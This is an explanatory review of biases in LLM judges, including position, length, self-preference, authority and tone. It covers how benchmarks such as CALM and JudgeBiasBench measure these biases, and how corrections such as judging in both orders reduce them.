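# Adaptive and debiasing methods for LLM judges, and how far they reduce bias

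## What is an LLM judge, and when is its verdict biased?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually written by another language model. It reads a question, one or more answers and some instructions, then returns a score or picks the better answer, often with a short explanation. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended questions with many good answers.

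Benchmark makers use judges to rank models. Developers use them in training, where the judge replaces a human labeller and its verdicts become the reward that a new model is trained to maximize. Judges also label training data, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to care about their biases, since biased labels can pass the bias on to every model trained on them. Companies also use judges in live products, for example to screen chatbot replies against a safety policy or to check that an answer is supported by the documents a search returned.

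A typical prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers and consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must briefly explain its view, then print A, B, or C for a tie. In one example from the paper, a user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A gives three near-identical lines about a growing money supply, while Assistant B explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as the judge, calls A's answer repetitive and prefers B.

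### Pointwise and pairwise judging

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks one or calls a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees a single answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging suits small differences that are hard to score, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise judging needs only one call per answer, but it can miss differences that a direct comparison would show.

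The two modes, scoring and pairwise comparison, often disagree about which answer is better. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then favour the second when it sees them together. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A judge's cross-mode consistency is the share of pairs on which its scores and pairwise verdict do not contradict each other.

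The choice of mode also changes how easily an irrelevant feature sways the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) added distracting features to answers and found that pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Pairwise judging can still be more accurate when answers haven't been altered in this way. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.5% in pairwise mode and 88.0% in pointwise mode on RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, while smaller models tended to do better in pointwise mode.

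### The main biases

Judge bias is a systematic shift in verdicts whose cause has nothing to do with the quality of the answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, illustrate the common kinds with one question: which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11? One answer is right. The other is wrong but has some feature that ought not to count. The table adapts their examples, except for self-preference, where it follows a similar list that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew up in *Justice or Prejudice?*

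| Bias | What the judge favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | An answer in a particular place | The right answer wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second |
| Length | The longer answer | The wrong answer dwells on its "detailed examination" of the decimals |
| Style | Attractive formatting | The wrong answer has a bold heading, "Analysis Summary" |
| Self-preference | Answers by the judge itself or its model family | The judge wrote the wrong answer |
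| Authority | Citations and references | The wrong answer cites an invented handbook of numbers |
| Majority opinion (bandwagon) | The answer that others supposedly like | The prompt adds that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer |
| Tone | A cheerful or confident voice | The right answer opens with "Regrettably"; the wrong one is "wonderful and exciting" |

Researchers have not settled on a list of biases. The two groups each count twelve, and both include position, length, authority, majority opinion, tone and cues about a person's identity, but they differ over much of the rest. Several papers call length bias "verbosity bias".

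The examples are crude, but recent judges are misled by such cues on harder questions. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%, about the same as a coin flip. Tone had a smaller but still visible effect. When the right option sounded sad and the wrong ones cheerful, the three judges chose correctly in 79% to 86% of cases. Professional-looking formatting on wrong mathematical solutions had the smallest effect of the three cues, with accuracy between 91% and 98%.

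Self-preference varies more from judge to judge. Zhang and colleagues compared the rating each judge gave its own answers with the ratings other judges gave them. The small model GLM-4-Flash overrated its own answers by 90%, while GPT-4o underrated its own by 38%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families higher, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did find the effect in a Llama judge, as well as in Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges. Each gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave it. Lowering every judge's ratings of its own answers would therefore make some judges more biased.

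### Bias and error

A wrong verdict is not always a biased one. Zhou and colleagues draw the line formally. A judge $J$ receives an instruction $I$, a set of answers $R_i$ and a context $C$, which covers everything else around the answers. Write $Q(I, R_i)$ for how well an answer does what the instruction asks. An ideal verdict depends on that and nothing else:

$$J(I, \{R_i\}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\})$$

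Real verdicts may also depend on irrelevant attributes of the answers, $Z_i$, such as length or tone, and on the context:

$$J(I, \{R_i\}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C)$$

The judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically when $Z$ or $C$ changes and $Q$ stays the same. It makes an error if it misjudges $Q$ because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly.

In an example of bias from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred Assistant A's answer when that came first and Assistant B's when the order was swapped, each time calling the preferred answer more detailed. Only the order of the answers, which is part of $C$, had changed.

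Their example of error is an arithmetic problem. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. Assistant A's total is $115 and Assistant B's is $295. GPT-4 worked through the sum, arrived at 100 + 90 + 90 = 295, and declared B correct. It misjudged the quality of the answer, with no heading, citation or flattering tone to favour B. But the line between error and bias is less clear here than the formulas imply, because GPT-4 solved the same problem correctly when it wasn't shown any answers. It could do the sum, but seeing a wrong total misled it.

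Researchers classify such cases differently. Ye and colleagues list "fallacy oversight", in which the judge misses a logical mistake in an answer's reasoning, as one of their twelve biases. Zhou and colleagues count it as an error rather than a bias, giving the example of a judge that prefers an answer stating that the square root of 36 is 7. The label matters because the remedies differ. Showing the two answers in both orders exposes position bias but does not help a judge that gets the arithmetic wrong. GPT-4 judged mathematics better when it had a solution to compare against. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten problems, each in both orders. It accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

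The definition requires a comparison in which $Q$ stays fixed, and not all experiments include one. Yin and colleagues report no accuracy for their questions without the added cue, so some of the 21% that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong under fake citations could be plain error. However, the same model chose correctly 99.0% of the time on questions from the same source with confident phrasing in place of citations, which suggests that it can answer most of the questions and that the citations caused most of the errors.

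The length-bias test in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) has a different weakness. It cuts the correct answer to a mathematics problem down to its final number, about 2 tokens (word pieces), and pairs it with a wrong answer that shows full working, about 139 tokens. Across eight judges, the verdict changed from right to wrong in 31.3% of examples. But a reader may want the working, so removing it has probably changed $Q$ along with $Z$. The two are also linked outside experiments, because a longer answer is sometimes better for what the extra words contain. A judge that marks such an answer down for length alone makes the opposite error, over-correction.

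Self-preference raises the same difficulty, since a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to the usual measure, the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives others. When Awuni and colleagues used this measure to compare each judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others, the results closely tracked the families' general strength (a correlation of 0.95). Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all. They then held the answers fixed and varied the judge, testing whether each family's answers did better with its own judge than with the other three. On this measure, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points.

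### The 2023 findings

Work on correcting judge bias began with two papers from 2023, which tested judges that are now several generations old. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. Vicuna won 82.5% of the comparisons when its answer came second and 2.5% when it came first. GPT-4, judging the same pairs, tended to favour the first answer, and changed its verdict on 46.3% of them when the order was swapped. The prompt had told the judge not to let the order affect its verdict. When Vicuna was compared with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model, GPT-4 changed its verdict on only 5.0% of pairs, so order mattered most when the answers were close in quality.

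Zheng and colleagues found the same thing with pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. They measured swap consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two answers trade places. It was 65.0% for GPT-4, 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. They also saw signs of self-preference, but thought they had too little data to confirm it.

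LLM judges became popular anyway, largely because of another result in the same paper. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The 85% figure excludes ties, and a pair counted as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The figure therefore leaves out the cases that showed position bias. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 63%.

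Findings on position bias have since changed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports position bias in none of five LLM judges from 2026, but length bias in all five. The swap consistency that Yin and colleagues measured, 87.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b, does not necessarily contradict this, because a judge comparing two nearly equal answers may also reverse its verdict at random. Awuni and colleagues note that simple random variation cannot push reversals above half of all pairs. Their older open models exceeded that limit, with reversals in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma 2. The newer judges' rates are low enough for either position bias or random variation to explain them.

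### Three meanings of "adaptive"

A fixed correction, such as judging every pair of answers in both orders, treats all items alike. In an adaptive method, the verdict or the correction depends on the item, the judge or the grading criteria. Researchers use "adaptive" in three quite different senses.

In *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive judge is one that adapts to the grading criteria. The paper writes the judge's behaviour as $\pi(y \mid x, c, m)$, the probability of a verdict $y$ given the material $x$, the criteria or reference $c$, and the mode $m$ (pointwise or pairwise). The same answer can then properly earn a high mark under a rubric that asks for brevity and a low one under a rubric that asks for full working. Adapting in this way does not by itself remove bias, since a judge could follow every rubric and still favour whichever answer came first.

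UDA, by Zhang and colleagues, adapts the size of the correction. It starts from Elo ratings, the chess system in which each result moves a player's rating up or down. A small neural network takes the two answers and the judge's own answer to the same question as input, and sets how far that comparison moves the ratings.

Bias detectors are adaptive because they intervene only when they find bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a separate model to read the judge's verdict and label it biased or unbiased. If the label is "biased", the verdict goes back to the judge with the detector's reasoning, and the judge decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the maximum number of rounds is reached. If the detector mislabels a biased verdict as unbiased, the verdict stays unchanged.

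## How is judge bias measured, and what do human labels add?

Researchers test LLM judges in two ways. The first is bias injection, in which they add an irrelevant cue to test items and count how often the judge's verdict changes. The second is to measure how often the judge's verdicts match those of people. Bias injection is cheap because it can be done without human labels, but without them researchers can't tell whether the original verdict was right.

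### CALM: attack and detect

Ye and colleagues avoided human graders, whose subjectivity makes results hard to reproduce. Their test, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), uses an "attack-and-detect" design. The judge compares two answers and returns a verdict, $y$. GPT-4o then alters one answer under written guidelines, for example by lengthening it without adding information. For some biases, the test changes the prompt instead. The judge compares the answers again and returns a second verdict, $\hat{y}$. In one example, both answers correctly give the dot product of two vectors as 11, and the attack adds a citation of an invented textbook on basic arithmetic to one of them.

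The robustness rate is the share of the items in a dataset $D$ on which the verdict stays the same:

$$RR = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(y_i = \hat{y}_i)$$

Ye and colleagues also ran each judge twice on unaltered items and called the share of matching verdicts the consistency rate. They needed this figure because they set the judges' temperature to 0.7, which makes a model's output partly random.

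The most useful comparison in the results is between how often a judge keeps its verdict when a cue is added and how often it does so when nothing changes. GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict on 99.0% of pairs when nothing changed but on only 65.3% when one answer took on an emotional tone, so tone clearly swayed it. On a second set of pairs, it kept its verdict 85.6% of the time when nothing changed, 84.6% after the attack added a fake citation, and 85.8% after the prompt revealed which models had written the answers. It changed about one verdict in seven with or without a cue, so those changes are not evidence that the cues biased it.

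Even with this baseline, a consistent judge may not be a good one. A judge that answers "tie" every time has robustness and consistency rates of 100% and perfect swap consistency. Changing a wrong verdict to a right one also lowers the robustness rate.

Real judges can be both consistent and biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and ran 16 of them several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable of the 16, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21, because it made the same position-driven choice on every run. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's swap consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they kept the original prompt as their default, partly because higher consistency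 might not mean higher accuracy.

### JudgeBiasBench: starting from correct verdicts

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, on human labels so they could count only verdicts that were correct before the cue appeared. The labels come from a dataset of about 40,000 answer pairs that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. Except in the length test, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, so that length would not affect the results.

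How they inject a cue depends on the bias:

- For seven biases in how an answer is written, such as length, formatting and tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers. It weakens or removes the cue in the better answer and adds it to the worse one.
- For gender and race, a statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", goes in front of the better answer.
- For majority opinion, the prompt states that most people prefer the worse answer.
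- For "superficial reflection", the words "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" appear between the two answers, so that the second, worse one looks like a correction of the first.
- For position, the better answer moves from first place to second.

Rewriting the weaker reply to look attractive can make it better than the reply people originally preferred. In one case that the researchers' checks caught, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and the rewritten reply became a useful guide to debating. To remove such cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges every rewritten pair and every pair with an identity statement, and a pair stays only if Gemini's verdict matches the human label. This left 291 of the 500 length pairs and 397 of the 500 tone pairs. The whole benchmark has 4,504 items. Two PhD students then checked 100 of the surviving rewrites and found that 95% contained the intended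 cue and 97% kept the original order of quality.

The filter removes pairs that the rewriting spoiled, but it also removes pairs on which the cue fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these may be the ones most likely to fool other judges. The remaining pairs seem easier. Before any injection, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 79% to 95% of the pairs in the nine filtered sets, and on 74% to 80% in the three unfiltered ones.

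The benchmark's main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after bias injection. With $y_i$ as the human label and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}}$ as the judge's verdicts before and after injection:

$$BSR = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}} \neq y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i)}$$

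If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and 12 of those 80 verdicts become wrong, its BSR is 15%. The 20 pairs it initially misjudged don't count, which keeps most plain errors out of the measure. The judge that always answers "tie" no longer gets a perfect score, since it has no correct verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges. Eleven write out a verdict, and these are either general-purpose models given a prompt or models fine-tuned for judging. The other seven are reward models, which output only a number for each answer. Three of the twelve tests don't apply to reward models, so those seven judged only 3,004 items. The table shows half of the judges. Its last column, calculated from the two columns before it, shows the net fall in accuracy across all items.

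| Judge | Type | Accuracy before injection | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | General | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | General | 80.4% | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
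| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned judge | 53.4% | 31.6% | 763 | 279 | 10.7 |
| Prometheus-7B | Fine-tuned judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | Reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | Reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | 14.2 |

The models fine-tuned for judging did worse than the strong general-purpose ones. BSR also varied widely between biases, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's BSR was 1.7% for specific-looking details added to the wrong answer, 19.5% for majority opinion and 22.1% for attractive formatting. GPT-3.5 Turbo's highest BSR was 66.0%, for length.

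Accuracy before injection was related to robustness but did not reliably predict it. All four general-purpose models with accuracy above 80% had a BSR below 13%, and every less accurate judge that writes out its verdicts had a BSR above 22%. But the two reward models at the bottom of the table were almost equally accurate, and one had twice the BSR of the other.

The identity tests are harder to interpret. One reward model, a version of Llama called Tulu 3, reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts when the better answer opened with a statement about race, and 33.5% when it opened with one about gender. A judge might mark down an answer about decimals that opens with the writer's race simply because the opening is odd and irrelevant. The gap between race and gender suggests that the particular identity matters too, but a neutral opening of the same length would be a better control.

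### Bias or instability?

A judge that flips a coin for every verdict would have a BSR of 50%, because half of its correct verdicts would turn wrong the second time, even though no cue affects it. Random changes also inflate the BSR of any judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on close pairs, though by less.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a BSR of 10.2%, but its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. After the cues were injected, 384 of its 3,777 correct verdicts became wrong, which gives the BSR. But 291 verdicts, 40% of those it had originally got wrong, became correct, even though the cues were meant to push it towards the worse answer. It ended up with 3,684 correct verdicts out of 4,504.

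If the second verdict were just another draw from an unstable judge, the changes in the two directions would be about equal in number. McNemar's test checks whether they are. Writing $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, it computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|384-291|-1)^2}{384+291} \approx 12.5$$

A value this high would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the cues did affect Claude, though only slightly. For the Skywork model in the table, with 288 changes one way and 243 the other, the same test gives $p = 0.056$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Its BSR of 11.4% is therefore compatible with no overall bias.

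BSR and the fall in accuracy give different rankings of the judges and different gaps between them. DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly lower BSR than Kimi K2, yet its accuracy fell more than twice as far. GPT-3.5 Turbo's BSR is about three and a half times Claude's, but its accuracy fell ten times as far.

The fall in accuracy can hide bias because opposite biases can cancel out. A judge that favors headings and penalizes flattery would lose correct verdicts in one test and gain them in the other. Gemini's filter may also have made the fall smaller, since it kept rewritten pairs on which a strong model could still identify the right answer. So the net fall probably understates the effect of bias, while BSR probably overstates it.

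A better solution is to measure how often the judge changes its verdict on identical input, as CALM does, and compare that rate with the measured bias. The rate varies between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts on identical input, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Instability could therefore account for much of a 10% BSR for Sonnet, but very little of one for Haiku. The rate also varies between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate over repeated runs ranged from 0% on several questions to 46% on a coding question.

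Two recent studies build such a baseline into their tests. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) runs each prompt three times at temperature zero, measures how often the runs disagree, and treats an effect as practically significant only if it exceeds this baseline by more than five percentage points. Even a harmless rewording may flip a close verdict, though, and rerunning the same prompt can't detect this. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which studies bias in model decisions more generally, therefore makes 20 random word substitutions in each text and checks whether the targeted change flips the verdict more often than the random ones do.

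### Results for newer judges

The judges in JudgeBiasBench date from 2025 or earlier, but Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges that include models released up to March 2026. They showed every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by only 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4, so some recent judges still have position bias. The researchers switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, and the results might be different with it on.

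Measured length bias seems to depend on the method used. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found almost no relationship, with a correlation of at most 0.010 for any judge and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used pairs containing a deliberately expanded answer, found a strong preference for length in the same model (+0.40). A near-zero correlation is also surprising because even an unbiased judge should often choose the longer answer if better answers tend to be longer.

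The judges that Yin and colleagues tested mostly resisted claims about majority opinion. When told that a majority favoured the wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right one 95.4% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 90.2% and gpt-oss-120b 88.4%. These figures measure accuracy after the claim was injected, so they can't be compared directly with BSR.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare a judge with people is human agreement, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. Its weakness is that some matches happen by luck, and the number depends on how often each verdict occurs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

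$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and human gave each verdict at their current rates but independently of each other. This expected agreement is the judge's rate for each verdict multiplied by the human's rate, summed over all verdicts. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and a human compare 100 pairs and agree on 76. If each picks the first answer 50 times, then $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$, and kappa is $0.26/0.50 = 0.52$. If each picks the first answer 80 times, then $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and kappa is $0.08/0.32 = 0.25$. Kappa is lower in the second case because two raters choosing at random at those rates would already agree on about 68 pairs.

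Norman and colleagues found large gaps between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time, but its kappa was 0.489. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. That can't fully explain the gap, because with $p_e = 1/3$, agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.78.

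Ties probably explain most of the remaining difference. The 84.8% figure excludes pairs that people called ties. A kappa of 0.489 with $p_e = 1/3$ corresponds to 66% agreement, the same as GPT-4's 2023 figure with ties included.

### How often people agree with each other

Agreement with human labels is only as good a measure as the labels themselves, and people often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two preference datasets and found that annotators were split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Other sources report much closer agreement. The human graders in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), who scored the accuracy of answers, had an average kappa of 0.801. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators gave almost identical ratings.

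| Human labels | Which votes count | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | Expert votes | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Expert votes | 82% without ties, 67% with ties |
| MultiPref | All four votes per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | All three to five ratings per answer | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three closest votes per pair | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
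| *Judge's Verdict* | Grades for accuracy | Kappa 0.801 |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Ratings by nine people | Mean correlation 0.967 |

Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. HelpSteer3-Preference, the source of JudgeBiasBench's labels, has a high weighted kappa partly because of careful recruitment and partly because of filtering. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". HelpSteer3-Preference kept the three votes that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also means JudgeBiasBench has few of the pairs on which reasonable people disagree.

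Disagreement between people limits how well any judge can score. Suppose the majority answer gets a share $p$ of the votes on every pair. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person with probability $p$. The 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench gives $p \approx 0.89$, so this judge would match 89% of votes. The limit is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs. With 62% of pairs unanimous and 38% split evenly, people would still agree 81% of the time, but no judge could match more than 81% of votes. The real limit lies between these two cases.

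GPT-4's 85% in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6's 84.8% in 2026 both fall within that range, although the two studies treated ties slightly differently. Judges have improved in the meantime. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. If a debiasing method leaves agreement on MT-Bench unchanged, there may have been little room for improvement.

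*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that testing whether a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other can give misleading results on difficult items. If researchers select the items on which annotators disagreed, those annotators will necessarily show low agreement. A judge compared with their pooled label then looks better than the humans, and a human in the judge's place can too. A fairer method is to treat the judge as one more annotator and compare it with each person separately.

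A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans provide the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, which suggests that carelessness does not explain the gap, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's did. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. People can also change their minds. When Zheng and colleagues showed their experts a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the experts were willing to switch in 34% of cases.

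The biggest difficulty for research on bias is that people have their own preferences about length and style. *Diverging Preferences* examined a sample of cases where annotators disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32% respectively. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better, and neither preference was a mistake.

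Instructing annotators to focus on substance may reduce the influence of style. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators given this guidance mentioned stylistic factors in only 5.9% of their written reasons. However, that figure excludes length, which was counted separately, and people don't always know or state what influenced them. If annotators favour longer answers, a judge with the same bias will agree with them more often, and correcting the bias could lower its measured agreement.

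## What can fixed corrections for order, length and scores achieve?

Position bias is the easiest to correct, because swapping two answers changes only their order, and coming first is not a good reason to prefer an answer. Corrections for length and numerical scores need stronger assumptions, because a longer answer may be better, and a judge may give many 4s because many of the answers are good.

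### Judging in both orders

Zheng and colleagues described two remedies for position bias. The more conservative one, which they used, is to judge every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie unless the same answer wins both times. The other is to judge each pair once, in a random order, which takes half as many judgments. Single verdicts stay biased, but over many pairs each model comes first about equally often. Other researchers average the judge's scores or probabilities over the two orders.

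The effect of averaging is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks the better answer, because quality and position can then simply add up. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose the judge's preference for the better answer is worth 0.5, and its liking for the first slot is worth 1. It picks the better answer with probability

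$$\sigma(0.5 + 1) \approx 0.82 \text{ when it comes first,} \qquad \sigma(0.5 - 1) \approx 0.38 \text{ when it comes second.}$$

The average is 60%. A judge with the same preference and no slot bias would pick the better answer $\sigma(0.5) \approx 62\%$ of the time.

The small shortfall is systematic. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, showed that averaging removes the preference for a slot but makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. For close pairs, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. A slot bias of 1 gives $D = \tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$ and a factor of 0.79, so log-odds of 0.5 shrink to 0.39, which is again a probability of 60%.

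Some recent judges have a much stronger slot bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated the bias of three judges comparing news summaries at 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all towards the second summary. With a bias of 2.35, the average in the example would be only 54%. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no slot bias (0.05) in Claude Haiku 4.5 when it compared answers to factual questions, so an estimate from one task may not hold on another.

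The better answer still comes out ahead on average, so the shrinkage matters little when a single judge ranks models. It matters more when a panel gives extra weight to judges that respond strongly to quality, because a judge with a strong position bias then looks like a poor judge. Across 15 judges, averaging left the median judge with 93% of its estimated sensitivity, but Llama-4-Scout with only 54%. *OSCAR* instead records which answer came first and fits a separate term for position. On MT-Bench, the only change this made to the ranking of six models was to move GPT-4 above Claude-v1, which matched the ranking from human votes.

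Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the shrinkage, since $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that this cancels position bias exactly for any number of options if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds. They tested it on classification rather than judging, with eleven models choosing among 20 labels. Before averaging, reversing the list changed 33% of answers on each of two tasks. After averaging over all rotations of the list, reversing it still changed 14% on one and 18% on the other, so the fixed-amount assumption is only approximately true. Accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points.

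On a task with two options, the share of answers that changed with the order fell from 18% to zero, but accuracy did not reliably improve. The fall to zero was guaranteed, because either order leads to the same two prompts. Likewise, a pairwise judge that averages over both orders has perfect swap consistency by construction.

Two verdicts, one in each order, are enough to separate quality from position in a single pair if the judge also grades how strongly it prefers an answer. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes verdicts from +2, when the first answer is much better, to −2, when the second is much better. Let $v_1$ be the verdict with a given answer first and $v_2$ the verdict with it second. The preference for that answer is $(v_1 - v_2)/2$ and the slot bias is $(v_1 + v_2)/2$. A judge that returns +2 and then 0 has a preference of 1 and a slot bias of 1. These formulas treat the steps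 between grades as equal, and they can mislead when a verdict is at the end of the scale.

Calling a tie when the two verdicts disagree has a very different effect on the original example. If the verdicts are independent random draws, the better answer wins both with probability 0.82 × 0.38 = 0.31, and the worse answer wins both with probability 0.18 × 0.62 = 0.11. The other 58% of pairs are ties. Slot bias cancels out of the remaining verdicts, and about 73% of them are right, compared with 62% for the unbiased judge, because the rule requires two matching verdicts. If the judge ran at temperature zero and always gave its more likely verdict, it would pick whichever answer came first both times, and every such pair would be a tie.

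Real judges also lose many pairs in this way. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did not let its four judges call a tie. The share of pairs on which a judge picked the same slot in both orders ranged from 24% (gpt-oss-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Some of these pairs have a clear winner, and *Judging the Judges* found that the rule can then discard a correct verdict. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that judging twice doubles the cost without making the judge itself more reliable. It instead swaps the answers in the training data.

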